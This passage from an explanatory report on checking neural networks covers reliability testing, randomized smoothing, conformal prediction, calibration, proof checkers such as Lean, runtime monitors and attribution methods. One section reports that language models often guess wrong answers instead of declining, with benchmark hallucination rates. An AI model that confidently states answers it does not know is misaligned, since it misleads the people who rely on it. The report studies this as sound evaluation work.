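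The 95% confidence level means that testers who follow the rule will state a false limit at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular network has a 95% chance of meeting the limit, because that chance also depends on how reliable such networks usually are.

The two-ReLU network shows how a statistical guarantee differs from a proof. Testing 1,000 random inputs would usually reveal no violation of the false claim that y stays below 1.999. The rule of three would then support the weaker claim that fewer than 0.3% of the inputs in the square violate the limit, which is true because the actual share is about 0.025%.

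The rule also applies to time. If an aircraft system may fail at most once per billion hours, showing with 95% confidence that it meets this limit takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years.

### Butler and Finelli's argument, and replies to it

Butler and Finelli of NASA made this argument about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that, at that failure rate, one unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure.

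They also considered whether testers could save time by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Extrapolation is even harder to justify for a neural network, because retraining it to fix one failure can change its behaviour on other inputs.

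Running many units in parallel shortens the test. In Butler and Finelli's example, 10,000 units would still take 114 years to produce the first failure. Testing for a rate of one failure per billion hours requires 3 billion hours, which a million units could collect in about four months. But nobody has a million units of a new product before selling it, so this evidence usually arrives after people have started relying on the system, as with the miles driven by driverless cars. Updating the network also restarts the count.

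Simulation is a better answer to this problem today than it was then. A flight controller that reads its inputs ten times a second receives about 10^14 inputs in 3 billion hours. A modern GPU that runs a small network ten million times a second could process them in about four months. Butler and Finelli objected that a real-time system usually needs the full capacity of its computer, but this matters less for small networks on much faster hardware. They also pointed out that someone has to decide whether each answer is correct, which is still a problem. The simulator must also produce dangerous situations as often as they occur in reality. If it leaves out a kind of sensor fault that causes one failure per million hours, running it for longer will not reveal those failures.

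Redundancy helps less than it would if failures were independent. If three separately written programs each fail independently on one input in a million, two of them fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Separately trained networks probably have the same problem, especially if they were trained on the same data.

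An assessor can also combine the tests with prior evidence, such as a proof or a record of careful design. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure before testing that a system will never fail, and knows nothing about its failure rate if it can fail. After n failure-free hours, the probability of a failure in the next hour is at most about 0.04/n. The worst case is a failure rate near 1/n, since a much higher rate would probably have caused a failure during the tests. Getting the probability below one in a billion takes about 40 million hours, or 4,500 years. This is much less than testing alone would require, but it is still not feasible for one unit, and it depends on the 90% figure, which does not come from the tests.

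Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that science supports only relatively modest claims. These positions are compatible because engineers can check a modest limit, such as one failure per 1,000 scans, with only 3,000 scans with known diagnoses, which a large hospital can collect.

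### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses sampling to establish local robustness. It replaces the network with a related classifier that is easier to analyse. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe the procedure for an image:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every colour value. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1.
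2. Run the network on every copy and count its decisions.
3. Take the most common decision as the output of the new, "smoothed" classifier.
4. Use the counts to calculate a lower limit p on the probability that the network makes this decision for a noisy copy.
5. If p is above 1/2, report that no change to the image smaller than σ·Φ⁻¹(p) alters the smoothed classifier's decision.

Size again means the square root of the summed squared changes. Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ(1) is about 0.84, so Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1.

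To derive the formula, suppose an attacker moves the image a distance r in some direction. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, so copies become more common ahead of the original image and rarer behind it. In the worst case, therefore, the network makes a different decision for exactly the images furthest ahead, and a flat boundary at right angles to the move separates the two decisions. Along the direction of the move, the noise is normal with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of the original copies lie on the near side of the boundary, so the boundary is σ·Φ⁻¹(p) ahead of the original image. The majority decision stays the same as long as the centre of the cloud has not reached the boundary, which means r < σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

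This argument holds for any network, whatever the number and kind of its layers. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed if we know only p.

Now suppose σ = 0.5 and all 100,000 noisy copies get the same decision. We can calculate p as in the rule of three, but with 99.9% confidence. Since −ln(0.001) = 6.9, the probability of a different decision is below 6.9/100,000, so p is at least 0.99993. Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, which gives a radius of 1.9. The radius shrinks quickly when copies disagree:

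| Copies with the majority decision | Lower limit p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | 1.15 |
| 90,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 |
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.12 |

A radius of 1.9 covers changing any three colour values from one end of their range to the other. It also covers changing all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 photograph by about 1.25 steps out of 255 each. Using more copies would increase the radius only slightly, to 2.2 with a million copies in full agreement.

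The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a hospital that wants the guarantee must also use noisy copies for its diagnoses. It can use fewer copies for a diagnosis than for a certificate, because finding the majority takes less evidence than calculating a radius. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per prediction with 100 copies. The classifier gave no answer for 12% of the photographs because the vote was too close, but this fell to 1% with 10,000 copies.

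### What smoothing costs and how much it certifies

Calculating a radius took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports 53 seconds for a newer method, compared with 80 seconds for the classical one.

An ordinary network usually performs badly on the noisy copies, because the noise is far larger than the changes that smoothing protects against. With σ = 0.5, the noise on a 224 by 224 photograph has a total size of about 194, roughly 100 times the largest radius in the table above. Engineers therefore train the network on noisy images or use a second network to remove the noise first. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) used a 552-million-parameter network to remove noise and a 305-million-parameter classifier in its ImageNet experiments. Together, these are about six times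 the size of VGG-16, the largest network in the verification competition's results described earlier.

A higher noise level σ allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise, so Sun and colleagues use a separate smoothed network to choose σ for each image. They prove that the guarantee still holds if the chosen σ stays the same for all changes within the radius, and they have checked their proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet with 10,000 copies per image.

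| Noise level | No change | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 for every image | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 for every image | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| chosen per image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Results have clearly improved since 2019, when Cohen and colleagues reached 49% and 37% at radii of 0.5 and 1.0. The zero in the first row is due to the sample size, because 10,000 copies in full agreement certify a radius of at most 1.6 when σ = 0.5. Choosing σ per image avoids this cutoff, but on ImageNet the simpler fixed level of 0.5 did better at every radius up to 1.5. The new method had a clearer advantage over an earlier method that also adapts the noise.

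Smoothing and proof tools suit different kinds of change. Changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 photograph by up to 2/255 gives a total change of at most 0.43, so a certified radius of 0.5 covers it. At that radius, the best smoothed classifier in Sun and colleagues' comparison has a certified accuracy of 57%, while the best proved result for 2/255 in the previous section was 66%. For changes of 8/255, which total up to 1.74, smoothing gives a certified accuracy below 9% at radius 1.75, compared with 35% for proof tools. This comparison is somewhat unfair to smoothing, because smoothing certificates also cover many other changes, including large ones to a few pixels.

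A certificate can also be wrong if the random sample is misleading, with a probability of at most one in 1,000 in these experiments. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even this probability makes smoothing unsuitable where security requires an absolute guarantee, and that reducing it takes many more copies. It instead presents a deterministic method that limits how fast the outputs can change with the input, for networks with billions of parameters. But false certificates seem manageable, because in the example with 100,000 copies in full agreement, reducing the probability of error from one in 1,000 to one in a million lowers the radius only from 1.9 to 1.8, with no extra copies.

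Computation is a more serious obstacle, particularly for small devices. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the network runs with a formula that approximates the effect of noise, and reports speedups of up to 494 times on such devices. The formula treats most of the network as linear near the image, which is accurate only for small noise. The certificate is only as reliable as this approximation, because the statistical limit accounts for error from sampling the approximation but not for error in the approximation itself. Lin and colleagues nevertheless describe the guarantee as formal.

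### Conformal prediction

A robust decision can still be wrong. Conformal prediction addresses correctness by producing a set of possible answers and guaranteeing how often the set contains the true one. This frequency is called coverage.

Suppose a hospital wants 90% coverage from a network that assigns a probability to each diagnosis. It collects 999 scans with known diagnoses that were not used to train the network. For each scan, it calculates a score equal to 1 minus the probability the network assigned to the true diagnosis. The hospital then takes the 900th smallest score as its cut-off.

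If the cut-off is 0.8, the set for a new scan contains every diagnosis with a score of at most 0.8, which means a probability of at least 20%. If the network gives pneumonia 55%, a tumour 30% and no disease 15%, the set contains pneumonia and a tumour.

The proof of coverage needs one assumption, exchangeability, which means that the 999 old cases and the new one are equally likely to have come in any order. If no two scores are equal:

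- The score of the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all the scores.
- If its rank is 900 or lower, at most 899 of the old scores are smaller, so it is no larger than the cut-off and the set contains the true diagnosis.
- If its rank is above 900, at least 900 of the old scores are smaller, so it is larger than the cut-off and the set misses the true diagnosis.
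- Coverage is therefore 900/1,000 = 90%.

Ties can only increase coverage. With n old cases, the cut-off is the score whose rank is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.

The proof does not require the network to be accurate. A network that assigned probabilities at random to ten diagnoses would also reach 90% coverage, but its sets would contain about nine of the ten. The size of the sets therefore indicates how useful the network is.

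The 90% coverage is an average over possible sets of old cases as well as over new patients. A hospital calculates its cut-off once, and an unlucky set of 999 cases makes the cut-off slightly too low. Coverage with a particular cut-off usually lies between 88% and 92%.

### Groups of patients and distribution shift

A method with 90% coverage on average can have much lower coverage for some groups. Suppose nine in ten patients are adults, and the sets contain the true diagnosis for 95% of adults but only 45% of children. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, as guaranteed, but the method fails for more than half of the children. Coverage can also be low for patients with a rare disease. If one patient in 100 has a tumour, a method that always gives the set "no tumour" has 99% coverage but misses every tumour.

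The hospital can fix this by calculating a separate cut-off for children from children's scans. It needs at least nine scans for 90% coverage, since with eight the required rank would be 9. With only nine, the cut-off is the largest score, so the sets may be too large to be useful. The hospital also has to know which groups to separate. It cannot calculate a separate cut-off for each patient, because no earlier patient has exactly the same scan.

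Distribution shift breaks the assumption behind the proof. Suppose the hospital opens a children's ward, and half its patients are now children. Coverage falls to 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 45% = 70%, even though the network works as well as before within each group. The hospital can correct for this if it knows the new mix, by giving children's scores more weight when it calculates the cut-off. A new scanner is harder to correct for, because the hospital can't know how it affects the scores until it has collected new scans with confirmed diagnoses. Until then, the sets may look normal while their coverage falls.

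### Calibration

Many networks also state how confident they are in an answer. A network is calibrated if these statements match how often it is right. For example, of all the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%, about 80% should be correct. (This is a different use of the word from the "calibration cases" of conformal prediction, which are the old cases that set the cut-off.)

To measure calibration, testers group a network's answers by confidence and count how many in each group are correct. If a network assigns 90% confidence to its answers on 200 scans and 150 are right, its accuracy in that group is 75%, so it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Engineers often correct this by dividing all the class scores by the same number before turning them into probabilities. With scores of 2 and 0 for two classes, the usual formula gives the first class a probability of 88%. Dividing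 both scores by 2 reduces this to 73% without changing the decision. Engineers choose the divisor that works best on cases with known answers, so distribution shift can undo the correction.

Calibration alone does not make a network useful. If 1% of patients have a tumour, a network that gives every patient a 1% probability of having one is perfectly calibrated but does not help a doctor identify which patients do. High confidence is also hard to check, because by the rule of three, testers need about 3,000 correct answers in a row to support a stated confidence of 99.9%.

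### How often language models guess

Language models often answer without giving a probability, so a simpler test is whether they decline to answer when they do not know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced *AA-Omniscience*, a set of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, for this purpose. Their company, Artificial Analysis, uses it to compare models. When the set launched in November, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

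Artificial Analysis's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It measures roughly how often a model guesses when it does not know. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) lists rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

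The increase from 51% to 59% may not mean that OpenAI's models got worse, because in October the company removed questions that had become too easy. The rate also depends on settings. Artificial Analysis' current page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Gemini 4 Carbon's rate at medium effort as 4%, compared with the 11% reported at high effort.

A model can have a low rate while answering few questions correctly, since one that declined every question would score 0%. The third-lowest rate, 8%, is from a small model, LFM3-1.7B. Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, 79%, and its net score, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, is 67. If this score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the description suggests, the model answers about 12% of questions wrongly. It would then give a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it does not answer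 correctly, but only about 13% of the answers it gives would be wrong, which is the more relevant figure for someone who has just received an answer.

Figures from different tests are even harder to compare. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed its hallucination figure for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% on the day of the launch. OpenAI used a different measure, so its figure does not contradict the 51%, but a buyer's impression of the model would depend heavily on which of the two they saw.

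### How these guarantees differ from a proof

| Evidence | What it is about | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Tests without a failure | The average failure rate in use | Independent tests that resemble use, and a way to recognise failures |
| Randomized smoothing | One decision of the smoothed classifier, under every change within a radius | Random noise, and a sample that is not misleading |
| Conformal prediction | How often a set contains the true answer, on average | Old and new cases are exchangeable |
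| Measured calibration | How often answers with a given confidence are right | New cases resemble the tested ones |
| Proof by a verification tool | Every input that the specification covers | A correct tool, and usually exact arithmetic |

Statistical guarantees differ most from proofs in practice when an attacker chooses the inputs, because the guarantees assume random sampling. A network that fails on one input in a million may pass every test, but an attacker who finds that input can use it every time. An attacker can likewise reduce coverage from 90% to zero. Proofs and smoothing certificates still hold, because they cover the worst change within their limits. They also hold under distribution shift. A certificate for a scan from a new scanner is as valid as any other, although the certified diagnosis may be wrong.

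Sampling has an advantage where rounding matters. Testers run the network on a real computer, so their results include any rounding errors.

Some methods combine the two approaches. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe quantitative verification, which calculates the proportion of inputs that satisfy a property. For the two-ReLU network, this would show without any sampling that y reaches 1.999 for 0.025% of inputs. But that figure is calculated as if every point in the square were equally likely. To calculate a failure rate, engineers would need data on how often each input occurs in use.

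## Outputs that can be checked without examining the network

The proofs and statistical guarantees described so far concern how a network behaves on many inputs. Someone who has received a single answer may only need to know whether that answer is right. If a network outputs 8,051 = 83 × 97, anyone can confirm it by multiplying. This check does not depend on how the network found the factors or how often it fails on other numbers.

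### Certificates for single answers

A certificate is information that lets a short, simple program confirm an output. If the output is a set of factors, they serve as the certificate, because the program can multiply them and compare the result with the original number. Finding the factors of a number with hundreds of digits can take thousands of years of processor time, but multiplying them takes a fraction of a second. Multiplying 83 by 97 confirms that they are factors of 8,051 but doesn't show that they are prime. If the user needs prime factors, the program must also check that neither is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, which is enough for numbers below 121.

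A satisfying assignment for a formula can be checked the same way. If a network is given the earlier formula, (a or not-b or c) and (not-a or b or c) and (not-a or not-b or not-c), and outputs that a and b are true and c is false, the checker finds a true part in each of the three clauses. It goes through the clauses only once, however many variables there are. The opposite answer, that no assignment works, is harder to certify. No known kind of certificate is short for every formula that has no satisfying assignment, so a solver may have to output a very long proof that rules out all the cases.

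For some yes-or-no problems, either answer can come with a certificate, a short proof that the user can check. Suppose a manager wants to split employees into two shifts so that no two people who quarrel work together. If this is possible, the split itself is the certificate. If not, the certificate is a ring with an odd number of people, each of whom quarrels with the next, such as Ann with Bob, Bob with Carla, and Carla with Ann. With only two shifts, two of these three must work together. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) uses the same problem, stated for graphs, to introduce programs that output a certificate with every answer. McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 such algorithms. They also want users to understand why a certificate proves the answer. The manager can see that the ring makes a split impossible without knowing that every impossible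 case contains one.

McConnell and colleagues prove that every deterministic program can be made to produce certificates, in a weak sense, without becoming much slower. This does not help with neural networks, because the construction starts from a formal proof that the program is correct. A network's output can therefore be certified only if the task itself has a natural certificate.

When a network's outputs can be checked, its opacity hardly matters, and even an unreliable network can be useful. If a network finds the right factors of a number in only 1% of independent attempts, 500 attempts will include at least one success with a probability of 99.3%, and the checker discards the failures. Mehlhorn points out in his slides *Certifying Algorithms* that the owner of a program can keep it secret and publish only the checker.

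Some checks save time by allowing a small chance of error. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 tables of numbers by the usual method takes a billion multiplications. A 1977 test described by McConnell and colleagues multiplies both the original tables and the claimed product by a random list of zeros and ones, then compares the results. This takes about three million multiplications. A wrong product passes with a probability of at most 1/2, so its chance of passing 20 such tests is less than one in a million.

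### How a proof checker works

A mathematical proof is also a certificate if a program can check every step. Lean is a programming language for writing and checking such proofs. The user writes a statement, such as "a + b = b + a for all whole numbers a and b", and a proof. Lean treats the statement as a type, like "whole number" or "text", and the proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function f that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so if p is a proof of A, then f(p) is a proof of B. To check f(p), Lean only has to confirm that f accepts proofs of A and that p is one. A long proof consists of many such steps, which lead back to definitions and a few axioms.

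The kernel is the small part of Lean that makes these comparisons. An AI system searches for a proof outside the kernel, which examines only the finished proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best applications for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

A person still has to read the statement and every definition it uses. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a sorting program works and writes the statement "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and Lean would accept the proof. The statement should also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

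Readers also need to check the axioms. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) presents a Lean version of a famous theorem's statement and includes an axiom named "omitted" that lets authors leave out proofs. This is a sensible way to publish a statement before anyone has proved it in Lean, but the axiom could also be used to prove 1 = 2 in Lean. Finding such a shortcut takes seconds because Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, but checking the definitions takes expertise.

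### Two AI-written proofs from 2026

The theorem van Doorn stated is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof that the list of finite simple groups is complete fills about 15,000 pages written by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to write the whole proof in Lean in 24 days.

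The formal proof that Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* has 43.1 million lines. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take four years, so readers have to rely almost entirely on Lean's kernel to trust it. The work also exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments. For one of them, in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, the team used a different argument from the published one.

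About seven weeks earlier, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented a Lean proof that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number above 2. The company's model Claude wrote the proof in 11 days, largely on its own. It has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is much easier for a person to check than that of the classification of finite simple groups, because it uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. The classification refers to 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional groups, and a reader has to confirm that the Lean definitions describe the groups mathematicians mean. If the definition of "simple group" excluded every group, the theorem would be true but useless, because it would apply to no groups.

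### Proofs about software

Proof checkers can also check proofs about what a program does on every allowed input. A well-known example is the proof for seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the core program that controls access to a computer's memory and devices. (It is unrelated to Lean's kernel.) The proof took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into tools and libraries. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, counts 200,000 lines of proof for 7,500 lines of C code, excluding start-up and assembly code.

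Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) covers the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and its partner Theorem started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs and report crashes. They turned each test into a statement about all inputs, and Claude wrote a proof for Rocq, another proof checker with a small kernel. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs in the process.

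Comparing a few weeks with 20 person-years exaggerates the progress, because the seL4 proof shows much more, namely that the C code does what a detailed description of the kernel requires. The proofs for the libraries show that a test program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, so an image library that turned every picture upside down could pass. This is still a large advance, since crashes and memory errors are a common way for attackers to get into a system, and few projects could devote years of expert work to ruling them out.

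The proofs for the "123 verified libraries" also cover only 239 entry points, the places where the tests call the libraries, and inputs under 64 MB. They assume a single-threaded program and a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. Most desktop computers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents the first published proof that covers the whole run of an x86 Linux program.

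*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post by kirancodes, describes a practical test of such proofs. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a compression program in Lean, and proved that, for files under a gigabyte, decompressing a compressed file restores the original. kirancodes removed the proofs and had Claude attack the program with about 106 million test runs. Claude found no memory errors in the program's own code, which is impressive for software of this kind.

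It did find two bugs in code that the proofs didn't cover. One was in the code that reads archive files, about which the agents had proved nothing. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then may write far more. The statement about restoring files also doesn't guarantee compression, because a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it. For similar reasons, seL4 still comes with test suites, which measure speed and exercise code that the proof assumes to be correct.

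If an AI system rewrites a program in Lean and proves things about the rewritten version, the original may still contain a bug that disappeared in the rewriting. The proofs for the 123 libraries partly avoid this problem because they are about the compiled code. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that, as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty shifts to writing the specification and choosing the model.

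### A monitor that can override the network

Engineers use a related idea, often called runtime assurance, for machines. They pair a complex controller, such as a neural network, with a simple monitor and a simple fallback controller. The monitor passes on the network's command only if the fallback could still keep the machine safe afterwards.

Suppose a warehouse robot is driving towards a shelf at 2 metres per second. The network chooses the acceleration, which can be at most 1 m/s², and the monitor checks its command ten times a second. The fallback is to brake, which slows the robot by at least 2 m/s². The worst command, full acceleration, would move the robot 0.205 m before the next check and raise its speed to 2.1 m/s. Braking at 2 m/s² from speed v takes v²/4 metres, which is 1.10 m from 2.1 m/s. The monitor therefore passes on the command if the shelf is at least 1.31 m away, and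 otherwise brakes.

The proof that the robot never hits the shelf is short. The robot starts at rest, so it needs no distance to stop. Whenever the monitor lets a command through, the robot will still have enough distance to stop at the next check. If the monitor brakes instead, the robot stops within the distance it has. The proof uses the equations of motion and a few lines of code but none of the network's weights, so it works for a network of any size. In the machine-control problems described earlier, where tools had to analyse the network itself, the controllers had at most a thousand neurons.

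The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. If a wet floor halves the braking force, a robot that starts braking at 2.1 m/s, 1.10 m from the shelf, hits it at about 1.5 m/s. The monitor also needs an accurate distance to the shelf. If a second neural network estimates that distance from camera images and misses the shelf, the monitor will not stop the robot. A laser scanner would be a better choice, because engineers can check its measurements more directly.

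Moving people make the problem harder. Someone who walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s covers about 1.7 m in the time the robot may need to stop, so the monitor has to intervene at about 3 m. In a busy aisle, the robot might brake most of the time. Some machines can't use stopping as a fallback. An aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback must find and follow a safe path. A monitor that prevents collisions also doesn't stop the robot from delivering parcels to the wrong shelf.

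### Answers without a certificate

Certificates and monitors need a condition that a program can test when the output arrives, but many important outputs have no such condition. A biopsy may later confirm a diagnosis, but it is a separate medical test, and a doctor who has its result no longer needs the network's output. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain is even harder to check, because a dry day does not show that it was wrong. Checking whether the stated probabilities are calibrated requires many forecasts.

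When a bank follows a network's advice on credit decisions, it can observe repayment only for the applicants it lends to. Suppose it lends to 700 of 1,000 applicants and 20 of those 700 do not repay. The bank cannot directly observe how many of the other 300 would have repaid and were therefore wrongly refused.

A program can still check parts of such decisions, for example whether a recommended dose is below the legal maximum or whether the bank used the applicant's actual income. These checks catch some serious errors, but a dose below the maximum may still be wrong for the patient. A network can also mark the area of a scan that supposedly supports its diagnosis. A doctor can examine that area, but the mark is not a certificate, because there is no rule that such an area always means a tumour. The network may also have based its decision on something else.

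## Tests of whether explanations match the network

A marked area on a scan helps a doctor judge a network's diagnosis only if the diagnosis depended on that area. Such marks usually come from an attribution method, which calculates each pixel's share in the output. Software shows these shares on a heatmap, with the largest in the brightest colours. Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the network did, is hard to measure because there is usually no correct explanation to compare with. Standard methods can contradict each other even on the two-ReLU network.

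### Five methods on one input

For the input (0.4, 0.6), the first ReLU receives 1.0 and the second receives −0.2, so the second outputs 0 and y = 1.0. Some methods also need a baseline, a neutral input for comparison, such as a black image. Here the baseline b is (0, 0), which gives y = 0.

| Method | Number for feature i | Result for x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂f/∂xi, the rate at which the output f changes with xi | 1, 1 |
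| Gradient times input | xi · ∂f/∂xi | 0.4, 0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | (xi − bi) · (average of ∂f/∂xi along the straight line from b to x) | 0.4, 0.6 |
| Shapley values (SHAP) | average change in f when xi replaces bi, over all orders of replacing the features | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Local linear fit (LIME) | wi in the formula c + w1·x1 + w2·x2 that best fits f at random points near x | about 1.3, 0.7 |

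The Shapley numbers come from switching the inputs from the baseline to their real values one at a time. If x1 goes first, y rises from 0 to 0.8 at (0.4, 0) and then to 1.0, so x1 gets 0.8 and x2 gets 0.2. If x2 goes first, y rises to 0.6 at (0, 0.6) and then to 1.0, so x2 gets 0.6 and x1 gets 0.4. Averaging the two orders gives 0.6 for x1 and 0.4 for x2. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, give the general formula for n features:

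φi = Σ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · (V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S))

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. V(S) is the average output when the features in S keep their real values and the rest take baseline values. SHAP usually draws those baseline values from the training data. With 3,072 features there are 2^3071 such sets, so software has to estimate the sum from a sample. (Exact calculation is NP-hard for neural networks.)

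Integrated gradients ranks x2 above x1, and the Shapley values reverse that order. Both calculations are correct. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (0.4, 0.6), x2 is always larger than x1, so the second ReLU stays off and each input contributes in proportion to its size. The Shapley calculation includes the point (0.4, 0), where the second ReLU is on and x1 counts twice. Both pairs of numbers add up to the output of 1.0, and nothing in the network makes one path from the baseline more correct than the other. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier example of such a conflict by Sundararajan and Najmi, who also pointed out that it is unclear which method is right.

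The LIME result depends on how far from the input the random points lie. The table assumes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. About a third of the points then fall where the second ReLU is on, which raises the number for x1 and lowers the one for x2. With a standard deviation of 0.05, nearly all the points stay in the original linear region, and LIME gives 1 for both x1 and x2, the same as the gradient.

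The baseline matters too. The network's output is 0 at all three baselines below, yet the Shapley values differ greatly.

| Baseline | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| (−0.6, −0.6) | 0.45, 0.55 | 1, 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 0.47, 0.53 | 1.2, −0.2 |

Near (0.4, 0.6), y equals x1 + x2, so a small increase in either input raises y by the same amount. Reading the second row as "x2 has no effect", or the third as "x2 lowers the output", would be wrong. People do read attributions this way. Bilodeau and colleagues quote an analysis of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival.

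### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem affects all attribution methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each depend on a single feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

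Completeness makes the attribution depend on the model's output at the baseline, which may be far from the input. Suppose a model has one input, currently 0.5, and the baseline is 0. The attribution must then be f(0.5) − f(0), and many different models give the same value. For example, the attribution is 0.5 for f(z) = z and also for a model that rises from 0 at z = 0 to 0.7 at z = 0.3 and then falls with a slope of −1. Yet a small increase in the input raises the output of the first model and lowers the output of the second.

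If a person who sees the attribution 0.5 answers "the output will rise" with probability q, they will be right with probability q for the first model and 1 − q for the second. They would do just as well by ignoring the attribution and tossing a biased coin. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because such a model may depend on only one of them.

The theorem covers every rule that infers a model's behaviour from these attributions alone. A rule's sensitivity is its lowest probability of detecting a behaviour in any model that has it, and its specificity is its lowest probability of rejecting that behaviour in any model that has a given alternative. The theorem shows that specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity, and random guessing already achieves equality.

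Two conditions must hold. First, some baseline values must lie outside the small range around the input that the user is asking about. Second, the class of models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with a suitable continuation outside it, made of two linear pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition. Linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

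The theorem is about the worst models in a class, which training may never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks, ten for each of five tabular datasets and three image collections. They asked whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They found the right answers by running each network on 20 copies of an example, with the feature moved by up to 10% of its range in either direction.

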